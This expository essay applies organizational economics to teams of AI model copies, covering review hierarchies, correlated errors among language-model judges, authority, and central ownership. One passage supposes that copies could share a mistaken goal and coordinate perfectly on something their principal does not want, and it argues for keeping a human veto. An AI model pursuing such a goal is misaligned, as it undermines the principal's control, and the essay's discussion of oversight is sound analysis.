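The assumption that subtotals lose nothing important fits AI work least well. Unlike a sum of five numbers, a summary of five reports leaves things out. One repairer might report that a hospital's boiler will be off on Tuesday, while another mentions that the hospital is sterilizing equipment that day. If the two reports go to different branches of the tree, the summaries may drop both details before any agent can notice the conflict. Trees of copies should therefore do better at counting, ranking and searching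 than at finding connections between small details.

### Why messages pass through a hub

If every agent in a group of n talks to every other, the group has n(n − 1)/2 links. A tree connects the same agents with n − 1 links. For ten agents, that is 9 links instead of 45, and for a thousand, 999 instead of 499,500.

An idle link between AI agents uses almost no resources, so the main burden of communication is reading messages. Suppose each of 100 copies sends a 500-token update to all the others. Each copy reads 49,500 tokens, and the group reads almost five million. If the copies are arranged in a tree instead, updates travel up and a digest travels back down. With messages still 500 tokens long, the group sends 198 messages and reads 99,000 tokens, one-fiftieth as many as before.

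A star, in which one hub is linked directly to every other agent, also has n − 1 links, but its hub still has to read 99 updates, as every copy did in the full network. A tree in which no agent has more than ten subordinates spreads this reading out, though messages take longer to arrive. The tree is also fragile because n − 1 is the smallest number of links that can connect n agents, so losing any link cuts off at least one agent.

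Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, explained why firms use communication even though it takes up agents' time. In their model, agents who specialize in one type of information process it faster, but they must also read one another's messages. Working together is efficient when specializing saves more time than reading the messages takes.

Suppose a firm has to process a sales report and a factory report. A generalist takes an hour over each. Two specialists handle one report each in 0.6 hours, and one of them then spends 0.3 hours reading the other's conclusions. Together they work 1.5 hours instead of 2. If reading the conclusions took 0.9 hours, the firm would do better with generalists.

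Bolton and Dewatripont found that efficient networks involve centralization, and that agents delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded. Pieces of information tend to pass through a similar number of agents on the way to the top. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), describes limits on who may contact whom as an important way to save on communication.

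Copying weakens the case for specialists, because every copy of the model has the skills a developer trains into it. In the example, two equally practiced copies could each handle both kinds of report in 1.2 hours, without having to pass on conclusions.

But practice also adds material to a copy's context. A copy that has just read half of a large program can handle the next question about that half faster than a fresh copy, which would first have to read the same material. That reading takes more computation. So it still makes sense to send related questions to the same copy, even though any other copy could have been given that half of the program at the start.

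The argument for delegating only under overload still holds, almost unchanged, when agents have the same expertise. A copy with too much to read can hand over part of the work, but one with room in its context gains little from briefing another.

A shared technical standard can serve as a hub in place of an agent. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes systems in which agents from many suppliers connect through one such standard. Each supplier connects once, so the number of connections grows with the number of suppliers, n. Without the standard, each new supplier may need a separate connection to every existing one, and the number of connections grows roughly with n².

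A standard lets agents exchange messages, but it doesn't make their work consistent. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is

bk^γ + dqk².

The first term covers checks that the firm can reuse, and their cost grows slowly because γ is below 1. The second covers checks between pairs of suppliers, where q measures how much their parts of the task depend on one another. The constants b and d set the cost of each kind of check.

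Take b = d = 1 and γ = 0.5. If the parts are independent, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the checking cost from 2 to 4. If the parts depend on each other, with q = 0.25, the cost rises from 6 to 68. A shared standard can therefore replace a coordinating agent when the parts of a job are separate, but not when they have to fit together. This reasoning applies to copies of one AI model as much as to agents from different suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company in this field, offer only anecdotal evidence for the cost model.

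### Facts that go out of date

Training is a good way to spread knowledge that stays true, but tax rules, software and medical guidelines keep changing. Klein and Wieczorek argue that the speed of change affects how firms organize. They expect outside specialists to gain ground where knowledge changes quickly and large integrated firms to do better where it is stable. A firm in a fast-changing field must keep rewriting its tools and procedures, while a specialist can spread that expense over many clients.

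Copying a model also copies what it learned in training, but each copy has to learn fast-changing knowledge separately. Between training runs, every copy that needs an update has to read it, including copies started later. When the facts change again, they all have to read the new version.

A collective can send each update to everyone or let one copy read it and answer questions. Let n be the number of copies, u the share of them that will need the update before it goes out of date, and m the cost of asking about it, measured in readings of the update. Sending it to everyone costs n readings. Giving it to one copy costs about

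1 + unm.

Suppose a supplier changes a price, and 2% of 1,000 copies will need the new one before it changes again. If asking takes as much work as three readings, having one copy read the price and the 20 that need it ask that copy takes the equivalent of 61 readings, compared with 1,000 if every copy reads it. If half of the copies need the price, asking takes the equivalent of 1,501 readings, so the collective should tell everyone instead.

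This is management by exception applied to news instead of expertise. The informed copy acts as a solver even though it has the same weights as the other copies. A searchable file could often do this job more cheaply, so an agent is worth using mainly when the answer needs interpretation or a search is likely to miss it.

### Layers that catch mistakes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) starts from the fact that all decision makers sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. How an organization arranges its decision makers affects which error it makes more often.

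Sah and Stiglitz compared two arrangements of equally capable reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one accept it. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project, so a project that the first firm rejects gets another chance. If each reviewer accepts a certain kind of project with probability p, and their errors are independent, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

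Suppose 90 of 100 proposed changes to a computer program are good and ten are bad. Each reviewer accepts 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. A good change is worth 1.

| | One reviewer | Hierarchy (both must accept) | Polyarchy (either can accept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted | 72 | 57.6 | 86.4 |
| Bad changes accepted | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Reviews carried out | 100 | 174 | 126 |
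| Net value if a bad change costs 1 | 70 | 57.2 | 82.8 |
| Net value if a bad change costs 20 | 32 | 49.6 | 14.4 |

These values leave out the resources the reviews use. The hierarchy is best when bad changes do a lot of damage, and the polyarchy is best when the main danger is rejecting good ones. The extra layer can be worthwhile even if the upper reviewer is no better than the lower one.

A hierarchy and a polyarchy make different decisions only when the two reviewers disagree about a project. The hierarchy then rejects it, while the polyarchy accepts it. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average.

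Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the arrangement. In an extension of the model, Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how promising a project must look before accepting it. Firms in a polyarchy set a higher standard than bureaus in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they accept and because some of the projects they see are another firm's rejects. In one example with this adjustment, the polyarchy earned more than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the projects were good, a case that usually favors the hierarchy.

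Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, later studied how large each form of organization should be. Further evaluation reduces errors but costs more, so at some point another reviewer isn't worth adding. Another AI copy may cost little to run as a reviewer, but it may also catch very few errors.

### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

The p² in the hierarchy's formula assumes that one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Two copies have the same weights and may fail on the same cases. Let e be the error rate of each agent, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated. If ρ is 1, the agents always fail together. The probability that both make an error is

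e² + ρe(1 − e).

The first term is the rate at which they would both fail by coincidence. The second is the extra amount caused by errors they share. With an error rate of 10%, the correlation has these effects:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both agents err | Share of the first agent's errors on which the second does not err |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
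| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of review proportionally more when agents are more accurate. If two agents each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, having one review the other cuts the failure rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the rate falls only to about 0.6%, which is less than a twofold improvement.

In the program-change example, suppose the two reviewers' decisions have a correlation of 0.8 on good changes and 0.8 on bad ones. The hierarchy then accepts about 69 good changes and 1.7 bad ones. If each bad change reduces the value by 20, the net value is 35.5, compared with 49.6 for independent reviewers and 32 for one reviewer alone. The second reviewer adds only 3.5 and still has to be paid for. The polyarchy's results also move closer to those of a single reviewer, because the copies rarely disagree.

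*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extended Sah and Stiglitz's approach to larger committees with correlated errors. If errors are almost perfectly correlated, every voting rule gives about the same result as one agent.

### How often models fail together

Li and Hai also measured these correlations. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They then estimated the "latent" correlation between the judgments underlying the votes. For repeated votes by the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones.

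Latent correlation is usually higher than the ρ in the formula above. At an error rate of 10%, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of roughly one-third. Correlated errors still limit how accurate a committee can be. In Li and Hai's model, if each agent errs 20% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.84, even a committee of unlimited size would err about 18% of the time. With a latent correlation of 0.59, it would err about 14% of the time.

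*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports the plain correlation between separate answers by the same model for 13 small open models. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. Copies of a model failed together because some questions were hard for that model on every attempt, not because the copies influenced one another.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

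N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With ρ at 0.78, five copies are worth 1.21 independent voters, and 30 copies are worth 1.27. No number of copies can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.28.

Some system designs don't account for this problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that separate runs of a model make independent errors if they use different random seeds (the starting values for the randomness in a model's answers). But Li and Hai's repeated votes also included random variation, and taking the majority of three barely reduced losses. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness in one model's answers, the correlation fell, but the most common answer was right no more often because the added variation was spread across wrong answers.

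Using different models helps somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

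Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some questions were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But the same approach gave a similar result when the task was to pick the better of two AI responses.

More recent and more accurate models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge pairs of AI responses in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On another set of comparisons about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the models' average accuracy of 71%.

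Greater capability may be part of the reason models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker open ones. But reviewers that make different mistakes are of little use if they make too many, and a committee that mixed the two groups scored 91.5%, less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

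Errors are hardest to notice when models choose the same wrong answer. If two agents give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On that test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

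People share errors too, though apparently less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These were older models, and the gap may be different for newer ones or on other kinds of tasks.

### Making a copy's review worthwhile

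Review by a copy can still be useful when the copies' errors are highly correlated. Many errors come from one copy's context, such as a misread message or an early guess that the copy kept building on. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context may avoid them.

Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by having models review 30 Korean-language computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 deliberate errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, it scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session, without the original conversation, and 27.1% when it did so in the original session. That difference is small enough to be chance. When it reviewed the work a second time in the original session, it scored 21.7%, significantly worse than in the fresh session.

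Using a different model for the second review helped more. One fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second fresh review by Claude brought the total to 64, while adding one by GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85. Some of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as one by each model. Claude was better at reviewing programs, and GPT-5.4 was better at reviewing tutorials.

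Song's study is small, and its records of Claude's reviews don't include the original output, so other researchers can't fully check them. The results suggest that a fresh copy is a better second reviewer than the copy that has already checked the work, but a weaker one than a capable model from another developer.

Rewording reviewers' instructions seems to do little to make their judgments more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked models either to choose the better response directly or to rate both first. Judges given the same type of prompt were no more correlated than judges given different types. Kohli found that the judges amounted to about two independent votes with each of three prompts. These experiments changed how the models answered the same question. Giving copies different jobs, such as looking for security holes or checking every calculation, might make a larger difference.

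Voting among copies also seems to help more when the model reasons before it answers. Two of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models did so, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. Voting among 30 copies instead of using one raised their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points, while the other models' scores rose or fell by a point or less. A long chain of reasoning gives copies more chances to make mistakes at different steps.

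Testing answers against reality avoids much of the problem, because a program crashes or a valve leaks no matter how many copies expected it to work. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models answer grade-school math questions before explaining, which kept the scores low. The models were right 34.3% of the time on average when they answered alone. With 30 copies of a model, at least one was right on 54.4% of questions, but the most common answer was right only about as often as a single copy's. A reliable outside test could have picked out the right answers that voting missed.

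Many tasks have no such test. When the models made rough numerical estimates, at least one of 30 copies came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 57.3% of the time, but nothing in the answers showed which estimate was close. The average of their estimates was that close only 33.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a single copy, because most of the error was a bias that all the copies shared.

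When one copy writes a test for another copy's work, even the test can contain the same mistake. Suppose a customer asks for a refund rule that applies "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery. If one copy writes a program that counts from the date of purchase, another may well write a test that counts the same way, and the program will pass. The customer's past refunds would expose the mistake, because those refunds didn't depend on anyone's reading of the instruction.

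## Who should decide when every copy knows the same things?

A second opinion can catch a mistake, but it doesn't settle who decides when two agents disagree. This problem doesn't arise in Garicano's model because its solvers only answer questions, and workers with free expertise would ask hardly any. But copies with the same knowledge can still observe different facts, and one copy's decision can undermine another's. Organizations usually handle such conflicts by giving someone authority.

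### Two copies and one van

Suppose two copies of a model run two branches of a repair firm, and each decides when its crews start work. Local demand makes some start time best for each branch. Call these times θ₁ and θ₂, measured in hours after the usual start (or before it, if negative). The branches share a delivery van, so the firm also loses money when their crews start at different times. If the copies choose a₁ and a₂, the firm's loss is

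(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + δ(a₁ − a₂)².

The first two terms are the loss from ignoring local demand. The last is the loss from a mismatch, and δ measures how much it matters.

Suppose δ = 1, and the first branch would do best to start three hours late today and the second at the usual time. If each copy picks its own branch's best time, the loss is 9, all of it from the mismatch between the two start times. Someone who knew both best times would start the first branch two hours late and the second one hour late, for a loss of 3.

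Copies that can't communicate can still get the loss below 9. Each knows that the other branch's best time is, on average, the usual one, so it moves its own branch's start only part of the way toward that branch's best time. The first branch then starts an hour and a half later than usual, the second starts at the usual time, and the loss is 4.5.

Now let the best times vary from day to day, independently of each other, around an average of zero and with the same variance σ². The average loss depends on who decides and what they know:

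- **Silent copies** each choose aᵢ = θᵢ/(1 + δ). Their average loss is 2σ²δ/(1 + δ).
- **A fully informed center** sets a₁ = [(1 + δ)θ₁ + δθ₂]/(1 + 2δ), and a₂ the other way round. The average loss is 2σ²δ/(1 + 2δ).
- **A center that relies on reports** uses the same rule with its best estimates of θ₁ and θ₂. If the reports capture a share r of the local variance, the average loss is 2σ²[1 − r(1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ)].

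The center that relies on reports therefore does better than the silent copies when

r > (1 + 2δ)/(1 + δ)².

With δ = 1, the reports have to capture more than 75% of the variance. With δ = 4, more than 36% is enough, because even a poorly informed center can coordinate the two start times. As δ approaches zero, the required share approaches 100%, so branches that hardly affect each other should decide for themselves.

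### Sharing reports without sharing a boss

This comparison unfairly favors the center, because only the center can read the reports. If each copy also sends its report to the other, both can work out the center's plan and carry out their own parts without waiting for instructions.

They can even improve on the plan. An imperfect report leaves something out, and the copy that wrote it still knows what that was. It can start from the common plan and then move 1/(1 + δ) of the way toward what the missing information suggests, just as a silent copy would. The average loss becomes

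2σ²[rδ/(1 + 2δ) + (1 − r)δ/(1 + δ)].

The table sets σ² at 1. In the top row the reports contain nothing, so the copies are in effect silent.

| Share of variance in the reports (r) | Center decides, δ = 1 | Copies decide, δ = 1 | Center decides, δ = 4 | Copies decide, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
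| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In this example, sharing information is valuable, but giving a center the authority to decide adds nothing. Copies that share their reports never do worse than the center, and they do better whenever the reports are incomplete.

The result depends on both copies working from the same reports. If the second branch's message arrives late, the first may carry out its half of a plan that the second has never seen. The copies also need a rule for breaking ties, because when either branch could equally well have the van first, both copies may claim it.

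They also have to get the same answer from the same reports. Suppose each copy's calculation contains an error with variance v, and the two errors have correlation ρ. The errors add

2v[1 + δ(1 − ρ)]

to the average loss. With δ = 4, unrelated errors cost 10v, while identical errors cost only 2v, because both branches then make the same mistake and still match. The correlated errors that make a copy a poor reviewer therefore make it a better partner when the aim is to match.

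In a large group, every copy would have too much to read if it saw every report, so it takes less work to have one copy read them all and send out a plan. That copy doesn't need the right to overrule anyone, because the others have good reason to follow a plan based on far more information than they have. They can still adjust their own part when they know something the plan missed.

### When people want different things

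Even if the copies can do without a boss, firms of people have one, which economists explain largely by people's different aims. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without the formal right to decide.

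In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The boss's favorite project is worth B to the boss, and the subordinate's favorite is worth αB to the boss on average, so α measures how well their aims agree. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the boss can expect

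- EB + (1 − E)eαB by keeping formal authority, and
- eαB + (1 − e)EB by handing it over.

Suppose the boss's preferred project is worth 1 to the boss (B = 1), and the subordinate's preferred project is worth 0.8 to the boss on average (α = 0.8). The boss has a 50% chance of finding out which project to prefer (E = 0.5), and the subordinate has a 60% chance (e = 0.6). The boss then expects 0.74 from keeping authority and 0.68 from delegating it. But subordinates who can't be overruled have more reason to investigate. If delegation raises e above 0.8 and E stays the same, the boss does better by delegating.

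When α is 1, both expressions become (E + e − Ee)B. If the boss and the subordinate always have the same favorite, the two arrangements also give them the same incentives to investigate, so it makes no difference who has formal authority.

The distinction between formal and real authority applies to AI agents. A lead agent may have the right to reject its subagents' work, but if it has read only short summaries of that work, it often has little basis for doing so. Aghion and Tirole find that giving a boss more subordinates shifts real authority to them in the same way, because the boss has less time to look into each proposal.

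Conflicting aims also make people less honest. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers a boss who can ask a better-informed agent for advice or let the agent decide. The boss does better to delegate unless the conflict between their aims is large relative to the boss's uncertainty. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds an exception when reports pass through a senior official with an opposing bias. The official's filtering can improve the information that reaches the boss, so the boss sometimes does better to keep the decision.

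*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies the same kind of loss as in the repair firm, with human managers who favor their own divisions. The managers can send any message, true or not, without penalty. A manager who wants to start three hours late might claim that four would be best, expecting headquarters to impose a compromise. Everyone expects such exaggeration, so messages end up vague.

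The next table applies their formulas to the repair firm, with δ and σ² both equal to 1. The middle columns show how much of the variance in a manager's local conditions other people can learn.

| Weight a manager puts on its own branch | Learned by the center | Learned by the other manager | Loss if the center decides | Loss if the managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
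| 60% | 97% | 93% | 0.703 | 0.696 |
| 100% | 92% | 80% | 0.769 | 0.822 |

When managers care equally about both branches, they tell the truth, and every arrangement works equally well. If they slightly favor their own branches, they should make the decisions, because they know their own branches exactly and still coordinate well. If they strongly favor their own branches, the center should decide, because the managers won't fully inform each other or take enough account of the harm they do each other.

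Alonso and colleagues show that the case for a center does not necessarily grow steadily as coordination becomes more important. If δ, the importance of coordination, rises from 1 to 4, completely selfish managers reveal less to the center (88% of the variance instead of 92%) and more to each other (83% instead of 80%). They reveal less to the center because it now leans harder toward compromise, which encourages them to exaggerate. They reveal more to each other because they need to match each other more, so they have more reason to listen. When managers put more than half but no more than about 61% of the weight on their own division, letting them decide is best however important coordination is.

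The older team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner assumes that everyone works for the organization's interest and that the only obstacle is the work of communicating and processing information. Copies with a common goal fit this theory better than they fit models in which interests conflict. The main reasons for them to have a central decision-maker are that it reduces how much they have to read and can break ties.

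### Same weights, different aims

Copies of a model don't automatically have a common goal. In Hadfield and Koh's account, a developer shapes an agent's behavior partly through training, which every copy shares, and partly through system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany a user's request. Those instructions are part of each copy's context and can differ between copies. One copy may be buying a house for a client while another sells it for someone else. Although their weights are identical, neither should tell the other its client's price limit.

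Even inside one organization, narrow instructions can create the bias that Alonso and colleagues describe. If one copy is told to make a website fast and another to make it secure, each may argue for its own part even when that makes the whole site worse. Copies can also interpret the same instruction differently. If two copies are told to keep customers happy, one that has spent the day reading complaints about late repairs could reach a different conclusion from one that has been reading complaints about prices.

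General Motors had a human version of this problem. Before 1918, as Alonso and colleagues recount, its division managers' contracts gave them a share of their own division's profits, whatever the company earned, so they could gain by acting against the company's interests. The company later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole company, and set up committees where the divisions' engineers exchanged information. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, thought the bonus plan did almost as much as the system of coordination to make decentralization work.

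The corresponding remedy for an AI collective is to put the overall goal into every copy's instructions, along with the copy's own task, which a developer can do easily. Firms can't easily get managers to pursue the overall goal, because managers who get only a small share of their own division's profit may put less effort into running it. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers could, in principle, design agents that don't shirk, which would remove much of the reason to reward each agent for its own part.

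It is less certain whether copies will then pursue the goal as intended. Hadfield and Koh stress that training makes an agent's goals opaque, so its developers can't be sure what it is optimizing. They also cite research, on models from 2025 or earlier, that disputes whether language models have stable preferences. Even if two copies agree with each other, they could share a mistaken goal and coordinate perfectly on something their principal doesn't want.

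This gives the principal a reason to keep formal authority even if the copies don't need a boss among themselves. In Dessein's model, keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, except when the conflict of aims is extreme. A principal who can't rule out an extreme conflict may therefore want a veto. A veto doesn't have to slow every decision. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action later at a cost. The principal then steps in only when the expected gain exceeds that cost. This works much better for a change to a draft program, which is easy to undo, than for a payment to a supplier.

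### A firm run by copies of its chief executive

How many organizations there will be is a separate question from who has authority inside each one. The most extreme vision of a large AI firm is in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where Dwarkesh Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but his copies could plan every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. Patel argues that such a company could act far more like a single mind, with nobody pursuing a separate agenda.

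Patel suggests that it might be worth spending $100 billion a year to run the central model that directs the copies, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions. The firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and put them on a thousand projects.

Patel uses Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to argue that companies able to create whatever workers they need would grow. In that theory, firms exist because making a new deal for every piece of work is expensive, and they can grow as internal coordination gets cheaper. A company that can create its own workers also has little reason to pay another firm's markup.

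The essay itself raises doubts about a single firm taking over the economy. Patel follows the writer Gwern Branwen in arguing that internal planning needs an outside test, which markets provide through profits and losses. A company that grows too large may keep getting better at meeting internal targets that have little to do with what customers want. Patel also expects the conflict between a firm's workers and its shareholders to get worse, since AI workers would know everything about the business and shareholders would know no more than they do now.

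Decisions in Patel's firm would be decentralized, because a copy of the chief executive would settle most matters on the spot without asking anyone above it. But the firm would still be centralized in the sense that one set of judgments would govern the whole company. It would also need all the copies to keep sharing its aims and to pass information to each other almost without loss, both of which are harder to arrange than copying the weights.

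### Hayek's argument

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* makes the classic case against running an economy from one office. Economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could have that information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck is about to make a half-empty journey or which warehouse has spare stock. Such facts may change before anyone can collect and report them.

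Hayek thought the people on the spot should decide, with prices coordinating their decisions. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less without having to know why it is scarce. In the repair firm, the equivalent of a price would be a very short report that anyone could read.

Free copying of expertise doesn't refute Hayek's argument, which is about local facts that a model's weights don't contain. Easier communication comes closer to refuting it. Alonso and colleagues conclude that local knowledge remains a strong reason to decentralize even when sending messages takes no time or effort, but that is because the managers in their model distort what they know, which copies with a common goal would have no reason to do.

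AI buyers might also make prices less informative. AI agents that shop for people may sometimes misjudge what those people want. Hadfield and Koh explain that these errors cancel out in a large market only if they are unbiased and independent. If millions of buyers use copies of one model, a shared misjudgment could make prices a worse reflection of what people want.

### A model of central ownership

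Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that a firm can send elsewhere and by letting headquarters process much more of that data. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

Their model concerns ownership, because whoever owns an asset decides what to do with it in situations that no contract covers. In one example, two managers run cafés in a chain. Each can put effort into learning the neighborhood's tastes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Once the effort produces results, the managers and headquarters bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns the café could run it alone if the talks failed, so ownership improves the manager's bargaining position and makes the effort more rewarding.

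If the manager can't pass on local knowledge, the manager should own the café. Hayek reached the same conclusion, but the argument here rests on incentives. Headquarters could take over the ovens, but it couldn't use them well without knowing the neighborhood. Central ownership would weaken the manager's incentive to learn without improving headquarters' own incentives.

If headquarters can obtain the knowledge, the answer depends on two quantities:

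- λ is the coordination gain. It is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters runs the cafés together. (It is unrelated to the λ in Garicano's model.)
- α is local autonomy. It is the share of the effort's value that a manager could still get without headquarters.

To divide the proceeds, the model imagines the three parties joining in every possible order and pays each the average of what it adds. A manager joins before headquarters in half of the six orders, and joins headquarters alone in one of the six. In the other two, everyone else is already there, and ownership makes no difference. Let v be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with headquarters and one café. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is then

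- v/6 + αv/2 if the manager owns the café, and
- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés.

Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' incentive to invest is also at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to be better whenever this condition holds. It can be better even when the condition fails. If managers could get 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet the condition. At 50%, the required factor is 2.5. Transferable knowledge removes Hayek's obstacle, but whether central ownership is better still depends on the size of the coordination gain.

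Processing capacity enters when a chain has more cafés than headquarters can keep track of. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K)[1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs a coordination gain of more than 12. That threshold falls to 2.4 if it can follow 50, and to 1.2 if it can follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K through longer contexts, faster computation and better search of stored records. But models use long contexts less reliably than short ones, so K may rise more slowly than context lengths.

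The model also assumes that managers care about their private rewards. That is reasonable for people, but copies with one goal wouldn't need a bargaining position to motivate them. Each would study the neighborhood whenever the benefit to the whole chain exceeded the cost, no matter who owned the ovens. The condition λ > 1 + 3α would then be irrelevant to where authority should be. The condition would still matter if different people owned the cafés and each rented copies to run them, because the owners would have private interests even if the copies had none.

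### Cookies, satellites and market shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence mostly from older computer systems. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built an expert system that gave each store instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide which products each store would stock and in what quantities.

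These two cases are about authority inside a firm, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report growing concentration among firms. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Other studies they cite find that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

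The evidence fits their prediction, but it also fits other explanations, since retail chains also grew through cheaper logistics, buying power and mergers. And not every information system has moved decisions upward. In the European and American factories that Bloom and colleagues studied, plant managers had more autonomy where software gave them better access to company records. The Mrs. Fields system instead told managers what to do. A technology's effect on authority thus depends partly on whether a firm uses it to inform local managers or to instruct them.

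The market-share figures don't show whether any local knowledge moved to headquarters. A better study would follow firms as they adopted AI and measure whether headquarters took over decisions that had depended on local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name this as a subject for future research.

### When headquarters' knowledge gets out

Copying can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, Goldfarb points out that much of a café chain's tacit knowledge is held by the people at headquarters who handle marketing and supply, while the local routine is often already written down in the franchise manual. If an AI model could forecast demand and plan stock as well as headquarters does, a café owner might not need the chain.

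In the model, Goldfarb's café owner has a higher α. If AI raised the share of value a manager could get alone from 20% to 80%, the coordination gain needed to guarantee that central ownership was better would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their logic can reverse when headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but maintain that central ownership remains more attractive where the cafés' decisions strongly affect one another.

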